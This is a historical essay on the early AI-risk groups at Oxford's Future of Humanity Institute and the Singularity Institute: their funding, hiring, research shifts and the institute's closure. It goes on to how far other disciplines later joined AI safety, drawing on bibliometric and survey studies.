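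Sotala (2011), in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, looked at how often other scholars had cited the Institute's next batch of work. The 22 journal articles the Institute chose to highlight had 59 citations, 39 of them to a single survey of cognitive enhancement. The Singularity Institute's 15 papers from the same period had one citation in total. Citations take years to build up, so these figures are a rough guide, but they suggest that Bostrom's team was earning its academic reputation mainly through its work on cognitive enhancement, a subject it later dropped.

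The second most cited of the 22 articles, with only five citations, is a better advertisement for the plan. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg considered what happens when scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Suppose that physicists put the chance of a particle accelerator destroying the Earth at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in 1,000 of a serious mistake in their argument, and that if there is one, the true chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then contributes

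1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

which is a hundred times the physicists' figure. A reader who wants to know how safe the accelerator is should therefore worry more about the argument than about the number it produced. This is a useful point that physicists could easily miss, and nobody needs to know more physics than they do to make it. But the generalists can't say what the chance of disaster would be if the argument failed, and the result depends on it.

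The Institute could also bring in specialists for a few days. In May 2007 it held a two-day workshop on copying a brain into a computer, with experts in neuroscience, computer modelling and AI. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussions into a technical "roadmap" the following year. Holding a workshop cost far less than employing the participants, though the two generalists still had to judge the experts' advice.

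### Who could be hired, and for what

Bostrom could not choose staff on his own. Sandberg writes that Faculty members from outside the Institute sat on appointment panels, and candidates needed work that these members could understand. Sandberg's own interview, in July 2005, took place in a philosophers' seminar room, where he explained neuroscience to the Faculty's staff and showed that he could design websites.

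Sandberg reports that arranging a senior post for someone whose discipline belonged to another faculty was nearly impossible. Oxford also made it very hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic record. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, spoke at the Institute's 2008 conference and wrote a paper with Bostrom, but he would have had little chance of a job there. These constraints favoured philosophers and young researchers over the senior economists, biologists and political scientists who could have checked the generalists' work.

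In September 2009 the Institute advertised a two-year post in "interdisciplinary science or philosophy", and Moral Machines' *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009) reproduced the text. Applicants could come from any discipline relevant to the Institute's work. The salary was between £28,839 and £38,757. The new fellow would do independent research but also assist Bostrom and help the Faculty with examining and administration.

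With Roache on maternity leave, Bostrom and Sandberg were the only research staff for half of the two years up to 2010. More than 170 people applied for the post that went to Eric Mandelbaum, who arrived that year. He was mainly interested in the philosophy of mind, and left about a year later for an ordinary philosophy job.

People who replied to Sotala tried to work out what a researcher cost. One estimate was $200,000 for a two-year post, including office space and travel, with perhaps one hire in two or three proving as valuable as Sandberg or Ord. That success rate fits Sandberg's later figure of 30 percent for contract extensions. By this estimate, the Institute had to spend $400,000 to $600,000 to find each such person, a large sum when its whole budget in 2008–09 was about £460,000, roughly half of it from private donors.

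The Institute appears to have spent only £135,815 of its £263,113 budget for 2006–07, so a lack of money alone does not explain its small staff. The reader who found these figures wondered whether he had misread the accounts. If he read them correctly, slow hiring is a likely explanation for the underspending.

Funding terms also affected what people studied. When critics complained that the Institute's research was scattered, a member replied, in a passage Sandberg quotes, that it lacked unrestricted funds and "we have to chase academic funding pots". The member added that it would be unfortunate if donors then held the less relevant work against the Institute. From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin provided £0.9 million for research into whether insurers all relied on the same few catastrophe models, so that one error could ruin many insurers at once. The problem was real and Sandberg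 enjoyed working on it, but he concedes that it was "not a natural fit".

In later years, when money was easier to get, the Institute still had trouble finding generalists. Many applicants seemed too attached to narrow topics. In 2018 it started a Research Scholars Programme, which paid promising young researchers to spend two years there learning to connect their subjects with other people's. It was the Institute's first attempt, thirteen years after its founding, to train generalists rather than look for them.

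### AI moves to the centre

Two of the four research programmes listed on the founding web page were about human enhancement. The page mentioned AI once, alongside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a technology that might influence the human future. The 2009 job advertisement did not list AI among the Institute's work areas. Of the three events that Sotala found for 2008–2010, two were about cognitive enhancement and one was about governing in uncertain times.

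Bostrom and Sandberg had been discussing superintelligence since the 1990s, but they had set it aside in their academic work, partly because they had to write papers that panels and funders would recognise. This began to change around 2009. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. At about the same time, the staff decided that enhancement would probably matter less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. The academic debate about enhancement had also settled into fixed positions, which left them less to add.

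In January 2011 the Institute held its first conference devoted to AI, where attendees received an early draft of Bostrom's book. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Stuart Armstrong joined the Institute that year and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both to do technical research on AI safety. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler also arrived in 2011. A study group on AGI discussed the book's chapters as Bostrom wrote them and wrote its own papers. The book, *Superintelligence*, became a bestseller in 2014.

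Money also helped. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the school's direct funding to 2012, but Bostrom also directed the school's separate programme on future technology, which brought in another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. Ough links the change to the end of the "AI winter", which must have made the subject easier to defend. But Bostrom's chapter had begun to outgrow the book before most of the advances that made AI fashionable again. By 2016, the institute listed technical AI safety and AI strategy among its four core research areas.

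### How far to trust Sandberg's history

Much of what is known about the Institute from the inside comes from Sandberg, who worked there from its first months to its last. He calls his report an "epitaph" and says it is neither unbiased nor complete. The Institute published the report itself in 2024, and Oxford's repository received it on 12 April, four days before the Institute closed.

He is most convincing when he admits the Institute's failings. He had no reason to invent the claims that his team did less relevant research "just to pay the bills", neglected university politics, and misjudged how its messages would sound to the rest of Oxford. He also thinks it kept its informal habits for too long as it grew. His early publication figures come from a report the Institute wrote in 2007, so they don't depend on his memory, though they are the Institute's own count.

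His claims about influence need to be read with more caution. He lists existential risk, the singleton and differential technological development as concepts "originally invented" at the Institute, but Bostrom had used all three in his 2002 paper, three years before the Institute existed. He also contradicts himself about AI. In one chapter he calls it a major focus "since the earliest days", and in another he says it was not yet a core part of the academic research when Bostrom began his book. The web page and the advertisement support the second version.

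Sandberg also leaves out most of the Institute's critics. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that a good part of its work was "of low quality" and perhaps harmful. She thought researchers should study the institutions that produce many risks at once, instead of treating AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers. Sandberg's account of the Institute's last years does not mention that Oxford suspended Bostrom in 2023.

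### The closure

After *Superintelligence*, the Institute had far more money than before. Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had given about £4.2 million between 2005 and 2016. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted £13.3 million, and the staff reached about 40 shortly before the pandemic. Much of the grant went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Institute from raising money or hiring in 2020. The Institute's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Bostrom had always intended mature subjects to leave the Institute, but Sandberg says that this team left to escape the Faculty's rules.

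In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In a farewell statement, the Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". As an example, Sandberg says staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into their account, after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Oxford gave little public explanation for closing the Institute. It said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on closure after doing so. Bostrom says officials told him the university did not have the capacity to manage the Institute. He asked whether the decision was related to a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, which became public in January 2023 and led to his suspension. He says they told him it was not, and Oxford has not contradicted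 him. The investigation into the email had ended in August 2023, when the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

People on both sides agreed that the administration had broken down but disagreed about who was to blame. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes the Faculty's irritation at staff who travelled without risk assessments, and at a SIM card that the Institute bought for a guest and forgot to cancel, leaving the Faculty with the bills. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that the Institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run the Research Scholars Programme, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research before relations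 with the university.

The Institute and the Faculty also had deeper differences over what made research good. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the Institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In its early years the Institute needed academic grants, so it had to produce both. Unrestricted donations freed its researchers from that pressure, but gave the Faculty's philosophers less reason to see the work as belonging there. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same Faculty but in a more conventional academic style, outlived the Future of Humanity Institute. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced that the Faculty would house a Human-Centered AI Lab for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with an entirely new staff.

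## Why the early groups were small

Most new organisations stay small, so the membership of the early AI risk groups is more puzzling than their size. In 2006 Bostrom had three salaried researchers, and the Singularity Institute was only beginning to pay proper salaries. Neither employed an economist or a scholar of international security, although both worried about questions studied in those fields.

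There are seven plausible explanations for why the early groups were small. The founders could do little about some of the causes, such as how universities promote people, but they decided for themselves whom to recruit and whom to tell. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 records what he intended before he knew how things would turn out. Other accounts are retrospective, including Sandberg's history of the Oxford institute, which he wrote in 2024 as the institute closed.

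### Money and its conditions

The early groups grew when they got money, and their work shifted towards what funders would pay for, as would be expected if money was the main obstacle.

Yudkowsky expected most foundations to have "fairly tight charters and purposes". If none of them would pay for his AI framework, he thought he could use it to build a program that taught children mathematics, which far more foundations could support. He called this a last resort because it would divert research talent and make failure considerably more likely. The Oxford institute made a similar compromise when it took European money to study cognitive enhancement. Sandberg later concluded that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum.

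Early funding helped bioethics grow quickly. Muehlhauser (2017) estimated in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* that funders spent $10–20 million on the new field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in Washington in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Bostrom's institute received less than the estimated total for bioethics in its first decade, and inflation had made each dollar worth far less by then.

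More money would have paid for more staff, but not necessarily for people from other disciplines. When the Singularity Institute's income approached $1 million a year, it still looked mainly for mathematicians and programmers. The Oxford institute seems to have left almost half of its 2006–07 budget unspent. The shortage of money itself needs explaining, since a donor who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not pay anyone to study it.

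### Careers within one discipline

University departments usually promote people for work that others in their discipline can judge. If this kept specialists away, the people who joined should have had little to lose, because they had either secure jobs or no academic career to damage. That describes the early groups fairly well. Hanson kept his post in economics and helped the Oxford institute as an unpaid associate. Yudkowsky had never been to university. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, the Singularity Institute said it wanted young people partly because they were "not yet entrenched in careers and status games".

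Most of the evidence about Oxford's barriers to hiring comes from Sandberg's recollection, although the 2009 job advertisement confirms that the institute offered short contracts. He adds that Oxford's insistence on conventional academic backgrounds sometimes stopped the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups.

Yet American universities rewarded some scholars well for crossing between disciplines. From the 1970s, legal scholars made careers by applying economics to law. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, joked that he got tenure for noticing that "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow". Few people had applied that idea to bankruptcy law, as he did. Henry Manne, another law professor, ran economics courses lasting several weeks for law professors and started a fellowship for economics students who wanted law degrees. Of its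 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts.

Muehlhauser tells this story as a success for determined fundraising, but law schools also wanted to hire the fellows afterward. In 2000, an economist who had spent two years studying superintelligence would have returned to employers who placed no value on that work. The founders could not change that, and they had no money to offer permanent jobs of their own.

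### Transhumanism and science fiction

Both groups grew out of transhumanism, a movement that many academics found embarrassing, as its members knew. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, writes that people had considered transhumanism "the realm of internet cranks and science fiction junkies". She is a severe critic of the movement but cites its own documents. In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes advised his fellow transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and available to everyone.

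The association could also lead others to assume that people held views they did not. When the science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he wrongly assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity. Horgan later admitted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview went badly.

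Gleiberman makes the stronger claim that transhumanists stressed safety to make their programme respectable. Hughes's advice shows that at least one of them saw a tactical advantage in doing so, but not that the fear was a pretence. Good and Drexler had written about the dangers long before, and the Singularity Institute gave up its original aim of building a superintelligence as fast as possible.

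In 2003 Bostrom made an argument for both wanting these technologies and warning against them, though Gleiberman finds it odd that the same people did both. Bostrom reasoned that every second's delay in settling space would prevent an enormous number of possible lives, while a disaster that made settlement impossible would prevent all of them. Somebody who accepts this will want the technology but will give safety priority.

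Transhumanism's reputation was probably not the decisive reason the early groups were small. Bostrom's team got its first large research grant for work on human enhancement, the most obviously transhumanist of its subjects, and other scholars cited that work far more than the rest. Oxford had also appointed Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association. The reputation may still have put off individual scholars, but people who avoid a subject seldom publish their reasons, so most of the testimony comes from transhumanists and their critics.

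The founders had some choice in this. Bostrom gave his institute a name that a philosophy faculty was unlikely to object to, while Yudkowsky's institute kept the word "Singularity" in its name until 2013.

### AI researchers who were not worried

After more than three decades of missed forecasts, most AI researchers had good reason to think superintelligence was far off. If this explains why the early groups were small, nothing the founders did would have interested these researchers until AI improved.

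There is some evidence that many AI developers had not considered the question at all. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". A researcher who has never heard of the problem needs only an introduction to it, while one who has thought about superintelligence and dismissed it needs a better argument. Tallinn also said that Moshe Looks, an AGI developer at Google who had heard about the problem, told others at a conference in Oxford to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

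In 2000, Yudkowsky had considered telling academic AI researchers what was going on. He thought it might be worth the effort but wasn't sure it would be "worth the controversy". Although the founders could not make AI work better, they could have informed more AI researchers.

The remoteness of AGI does not explain well why other scholars stayed away. An economist can model how intelligent machines would affect wages, as Hanson did, without believing that they are near. Scholars also write about much more distant events. The 2008 volume on catastrophic risks opened its survey of dangers with an astrophysicist's account of the death of the sun and the fate of the universe.

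### The search for exceptional people

In his plan, Yudkowsky wanted the first recruits to be "founders, funders, writers, and genius-level programmers". He quoted a joke by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". About a decade later, he was still looking for winners of international mathematics and programming contests, and thought that recruiting from Google or Intel would set the standard too low. A member of Bostrom's institute in Oxford told Sandberg that nobody could copy the institute from a template because it depended on "having the right (rare) people".

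If very high standards kept a group small, it would have turned away capable applicants it could afford to hire. The Oxford institute may have done this, since it had unspent money in its budget. The fact that 170 people applied for a single post there is weaker evidence, because an institute with one vacancy has to reject all but one applicant, whatever its standards. High standards can hardly have kept the Singularity Institute small before 2006, because it could barely pay Yudkowsky.

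From June 2009, the Singularity Institute opened up to more people by hosting visitors for one week to three months and paying for their flights, rooms and meals. In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, it told applicants that the number of people working on the problem was "frighteningly small", so one more person might change the outcome.

High standards explain what kind of people joined better than they explain how many. The institute looked for young people in mathematics and computer science because it thought they were more open to radical ideas and better at inventing new mathematics. It planned to spend about $30,000 on a summer programme for mathematically gifted high-school students. It also saw a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky was publishing online as one of its best ways to reach university mathematics departments. A fifty-year-old arms control expert would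 have met none of these criteria. The institute chose them itself and explained why in writing while it was still recruiting.

### A deliberately narrow audience

Yudkowsky's publicity strategy is the best documented of the founders' choices. He hoped for "no interference from politicians, no fad television programs about the Singularity", and for opponents of technology to be busy with something else. He worried about the reactions of Greenpeace, televangelists and truck drivers who had lost their jobs, among others.

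He planned to start with Slashdot, a news website popular with programmers, the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000* and two science fiction magazines. By his rough estimate, at least 1,000 people had to read an article for it to produce one useful helper, but he expected to do about ten times better among readers already comfortable with the most advanced technologies. Finding 20 helpers would take 20,000 ordinary readers or 2,000 well-chosen ones. Choosing the smaller audience was sensible for somebody with no publicity budget, but it also made new recruits likely to resemble the old ones.

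Yudkowsky graded audiences by "future shock", meaning how advanced a technology they could comfortably contemplate, and wanted writers to avoid taking readers up more than two levels at once. An article for readers at the lower levels could mention nanotechnology and AI, but not minds with godlike powers. Readers who wanted more could follow links to websites that covered more advanced ideas. A lawyer or diplomat who read only the first article would not have learned what the institute expected to happen, and so could not have offered useful advice about it.

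However, Yudkowsky doubted that the strategy would work. He asked whether the idea could stay within a small, friendly audience and answered, "Probably not", because somebody else would spread it. He had also given up on approaching famous people directly. Most of the people he needed kept strangers away, so they would have to read an article and contact him.

The Singularity Institute soon gave up much of the plan, and by 2006 it was inviting the public to a free conference. Bostrom's group at Oxford sought attention from the start, and in November 2006 it launched *Overcoming Bias*, a public blog about rationality and the future. A wish to avoid attention might therefore help explain why the institute was small in its first few years, but not why Oxford had so few specialists.

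### Little for a specialist to work with

A psychologist or political scientist who took the danger seriously would still have had trouble contributing. There were no superintelligent machines to observe, transhumanists ran the main journal open to the subject, and there was no agreed way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Under these conditions, most interested specialists gave a talk or wrote a chapter and then returned to their own work.

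The founders complained about this at the time, as Yudkowsky did in his 2006 chapter on AI. Three years later, in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, the Singularity Institute was still asking for help with papers that would start academic literatures on AI risk.

Some of the gap was the institute's own fault. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised it at length on behalf of GiveWell, where he was co-executive director. Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct, especially about its past competence as an organisation, or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". The founders could not have produced data about machines that didn't exist, but in twelve years they could have written out their arguments clearly enough for an outsider to find the mistakes.

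Having a problem to work on was not always enough to attract scholars. In 1998 Hanson modeled machine workers in equations any economist could follow, but most economic research on advanced AI came much later.

New fields also have to start without journals or textbooks. Bioethics had neither until its first institutes produced them, but it had real cases to study. Doctors had begun to transplant hearts, and Americans had learned that government researchers in Tuskegee had left men with syphilis untreated. Government commissions and courts needed advice on such matters, and the American Medical Association was reluctant to give it. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did. In 2000, there were no court cases about superintelligence, and nobody was seeking advice from the founders of AI risk research.

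### Nanotechnology without Drexler

Nanotechnology is a useful test because it began with the same people and the same reputation as AI risk. Yudkowsky remembered when it was "a loony dream, not something that got featured in Time and Business Week". By 2000 it had appeared in both magazines, and the US government was starting a research programme that would receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In the meantime, scientists had moved single atoms, and researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. Evidently, a subject regarded as science fiction could become respectable within about fifteen years if laboratories had results to show.

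But most of the money went to chemistry and materials science. Muehlhauser notes that the programme largely excluded Drexler and set aside his ideas about assemblers in favour of more feasible work. He suspects that Drexler's supporters had made enemies by courting the public before doing much technical work and by speaking dismissively of chemists, who resented the attention and kept them out.

Muehlhauser sees the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. One cryonicist says that the scientists who study living tissue at low temperatures changed their society's rules to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser warns that this account may be biased.

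He is also very unsure that such quarrels made much difference, and thinks both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. His study relies on later histories and, for nanotechnology, on conversations with early supporters, but he could not publish his notes from those conversations. He chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in 2016, and as a former director of the Singularity Institute, he had a personal interest in the comparison.

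Even so, some of what he describes resembles the early work on AI risk. Yudkowsky disparaged academic AI in the same plan in which he wondered whether to tell its researchers what he was doing. AI researchers mostly seem to have ignored him, and there was no known opposition as organised as the campaign against cryonics. The comparison also undercuts the complaint that the founders sought too little publicity, since Drexler reached a very large audience and still lost the support of chemists. Both men most needed to reach experts in the neighbouring science.

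### Machine ethics without superintelligence

Machine ethics is a closer comparison. Its researchers try to build programs that take moral considerations into account, and in the early 2000s they needed computer scientists and philosophers to work together, as the AI risk groups did. In autumn 2005 they held a symposium under the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the professional society for AI researchers. *The status of machine ethics* (2007), a report on the meeting, confirms that both computer scientists and philosophers attended.

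Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had helped organise it. Two years later, in *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) told AI researchers and ethicists to respect each other's expertise. They warned that making moral decisions every day does not make someone an expert in ethics. Yudkowsky had taken nearly the opposite view in 2000, when he wanted to leave the deepest questions about a superintelligence to its engineers.

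The US National Science Foundation had also given the Andersons one of its small grants for exploratory research, which its staff could award without outside review. According to *SGER*, the award summary, they promised two prototype programs for limited tasks, a paper setting out the aims of the field, a website and the symposium. One program they helped write dealt with a patient who refuses an operation that the doctor believes will save the patient's life. It advised the doctor whether to accept the refusal or ask further questions.

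Machine ethicists found it easier to bring the two disciplines together, but not necessarily to hire anyone. They had a small grant and a symposium rather than an institute with salaried staff, and the participants kept their ordinary jobs, much as the speakers at Foresight's conferences had since 1989.

The symposium gave little space to superintelligence. The papers in AAAI (2005) include studies of Asimov's laws, a robot that follows utilitarian ethics, and how AI might help people understand moral thinking. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), which argued that superintelligent machines would end the rough equality of intelligence among people and called for a political movement to regulate the machines' motives. The organisers rejected the paper but offered him a poster and a short abstract.

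In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that nobody at the meeting had seriously discussed what intelligent machines would do to society, such as putting nearly everyone out of work, and he blamed poor reviewing. One speaker, Selmer Bringsjord, had raised Bill Joy's warnings about the future, but only to rebut them. Hibbard also knew of another rejected paper on these questions, by a well-known writer on AI ethics.

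Hibbard was not an impartial judge of his own paper, and the reviewers may have thought it weak. Two rejections are too few to prove that they disliked the subject. But neither poor credentials nor loyalty to Yudkowsky can explain the rejections, because Hibbard had a university post and no connection with the Singularity Institute, whose ideas he had criticised. If the reviewers did prefer narrower subjects, one likely reason is that they could check such work. They could ask a doctor whether a program had given good advice about a patient's refusal, but they had no comparable way to test a proposal for governing machines that nobody knew how to build.

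## How far other disciplines were brought in after 2005

The small groups of 2005 grew into the field of AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, put its size at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had started with a handful. Growth alone doesn't show that the early appeals to other disciplines succeeded, because the new workers could all be computer scientists.

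### Who has a job in AI safety

McAleese divided his total into about 600 people doing technical research and 500 doing other work, such as policy research and campaigning. His estimates for 2022 had been 300 and 100. If both sets of figures are right, the number of people doing technical research doubled in three years, while the number doing other work grew fivefold.

He found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. His lists contain 70 technical organisations with 645 people and 45 others with 489. They include some mistakes, such as listing Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on the governance of the most advanced AI.

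Another reader, a university researcher in technical safety, thought the omissions mattered more. Many people do safety research at universities and companies that don't use the label, and McAleese had probably missed Chinese institutes. McAleese agreed that he had really counted the people at AI safety organisations, so the true number in September 2025 was probably higher than 1,100, and more than a year has passed since then.

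McAleese's growth curves are less reliable than his totals. He estimated that the technical staff grew by 21 percent a year, but he told a reader that he had assumed each organisation had always been its present size. He therefore counted ten technical safety researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, when it had barely opened and its staff were about to spend years on human enhancement. Because his figures for the early years are too high, the real growth was faster.

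People counted as "non-technical" also don't necessarily come from another discipline. A programmer who moves into policy counts as non-technical, and a psychologist who tests chatbots may count as technical. Of the 489 people, 79 work for groups that McAleese classed as advocacy, such as Pause AI. He classed only two of the technical groups as "interdisciplinary", PIBBSS and ACS, with five people each.

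Still, a political scientist or lawyer who worries about advanced AI can now get a paid job working on it, which neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky could offer in 2005. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as a team in Bostrom's institute, has 40 people on the list. Governments employ more, with 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute across the two lists, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the equivalent American centre. Posner's official panel of experts never met, but these government offices do some of what he wanted.

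Most of this recruitment came late. Non-technical work began to grow faster around 2023, just after ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of ministers and newspapers. The number of researchers listing "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. This fits the explanation that specialists had stayed away partly because they had little to study.

All these numbers depend on how the field is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered a simple definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argued that this conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk. Under the simple definition, someone who studies biased hiring software works in AI safety, and the figure of 1,100 is far too low.

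Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also favoured a broad view. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as wrongly labelled or unusual data. They concluded that AI safety continues a long tradition of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. But their search terms included "robust", which would also find papers on tasks such as recognising blurred photographs, by engineers who had never read Bostrom. The review is good evidence that much safety work has nothing to do with extinction, but it can't show that anyone answered the early appeals.

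### What the papers on existential risk leave out

A discipline can also contribute through its published ideas, without anyone being hired. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg, examined peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk. Among other things, they asked which economic, political and material conditions the papers considered.

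A search of two large databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024 found 233 entries. Removing duplicates, passing mentions and papers on other subjects left 81, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, data centres and relations between governments. Most of the writers were computer scientists and engineers, along with some analytic philosophers, and few drew on the humanities or social sciences. One exception was Thorstad, who asked whether physical limits and scarce resources would slow the growth of machine intelligence. Another was Leggett, who compared a superintelligence beyond human control to an economic system that already pursues only a return on capital.

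Thirty years earlier, Gubrud and Hanson had tried to describe the armies and labour markets that intelligent machines would enter. If the review is right, later academic writers on extinction mostly dropped such questions. But "scarce" is the reviewers' judgement, and they didn't count the authors' disciplines. They acknowledged that critics of the dominant view seem to publish outside the two databases they searched. Their search would also miss an economist who wrote about machines and wages without mentioning extinction or catastrophe, as Hanson did in his growth model.

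The reviewers went further and suggested that policymakers should regard these futures as "wishful worries" rather than plausible risks. That doesn't follow from a lack of social science. A writer who overlooks the supply of chips may be wrong about when a dangerous machine will arrive, but this has no bearing on whether the machine would follow instructions. The review also makes a mistake that a computer scientist would probably have caught. It calls AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, "Aleph Alpha", which is the name of a German AI company.

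### Who works with whom

Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI systems already cause, such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs, and who should be held responsible for them. They draw on law, sociology and critical theory more than AI safety researchers do, so they would be an obvious choice to help with the questions the early groups wanted other disciplines to answer.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how much the AI safety and AI ethics communities collaborate. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used lists of typical safety and ethics terms, followed by a language model, to select 6,442 relevant papers. They labelled each paper by the terms it contained and each author by their papers. They then mapped which authors had written together,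 excluding anyone with only one paper.

In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations joined authors from the same community. Roytburg and Miller did not get a figure that high when they shuffled the community labels at random, so chance doesn't explain it. The links between the communities also depended on few people. Five percent of papers supplied more than 85 percent of those links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within a community from 83.1 to 90.7 percent.

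Their classification of authors makes the divide look less severe:

| Terms used | Papers | Authors with two or more papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 (44.6%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Ethics only | 2,959 (45.9%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Both | 609 (9.5%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Few papers used both vocabularies, but just over half of the authors with at least two papers used both somewhere in their work. Researchers in any subject write mostly with people who share their interests. Roytburg and Miller compared the network with random networks but not with another pair of neighbouring subjects, such as translation and speech recognition, so it is hard to say whether 83 percent is unusual.

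The study also provides little information about scholars outside computing. It leaves out lawyers who publish in law reviews, and it counts a philosopher and an engineer who write a safety paper together as two safety researchers. It measures a split between two groups at AI conferences, which was only part of Bostrom's concern when he called for people to connect the disciplines.

Roytburg and Miller connected the split with two complaints. Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction takes money and attention from people AI is harming now, and some engineers think a demand for "justice" is too vague to build into a program. Meeting more often would not settle either complaint.

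Sociologists have also taken an interest in the people who connect separate groups. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for an August 2026 conference, describes researchers with "hybrid credentials" whose collaborations connect universities and companies. Like Bostrom's polymaths, these researchers have more than one background, but they connect institutions, and they may all be computer scientists.

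### Why safety researchers seldom study people

Yudkowsky drew on published psychology experiments. AI safety researchers seldom run their own, although they now can because people use AI systems every day. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics why, and interviewed 17. They asked about any research that collects data directly from people, including surveys, interviews and experiments.

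Respondents in every discipline valued such research more than they practised it. Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, favoured research on people over methods such as automated tests more strongly than technical researchers did.

That preference depended on the danger in question. For a serious and current risk, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives. Being a technical researcher lowered the difference by 0.32 points, and a distant risk lowered it by 0.33. A technical researcher thinking about a serious but distant risk would therefore see almost no difference:

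0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09

This is less hostile than the charge that engineers dismiss social science. It also makes some sense, since nobody can observe how people behave around a superintelligence that doesn't exist. But a psychologist could study how today's users respond to a persuasive machine, which would bear on Vinge's worry about "helpful advice" from a confined machine.

The main obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time 2.6 and lack of money 2.3 on average. One interviewee lost the grant for a planned $300,000 study of people's brains as they worked with AI. Another said a computational paper cost less than $1,000. This difference gives researchers who need publications a reason to choose computational work.

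Damage to careers scored only 0.93, which seems to count against the view that universities punish people for crossing between disciplines, though the score leaves out anyone who had already been driven out. The interviews also contain some bad cases. One doctoral student, whose adviser wanted better test scores and AGI, planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that mattered while making the work look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies of people because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research.

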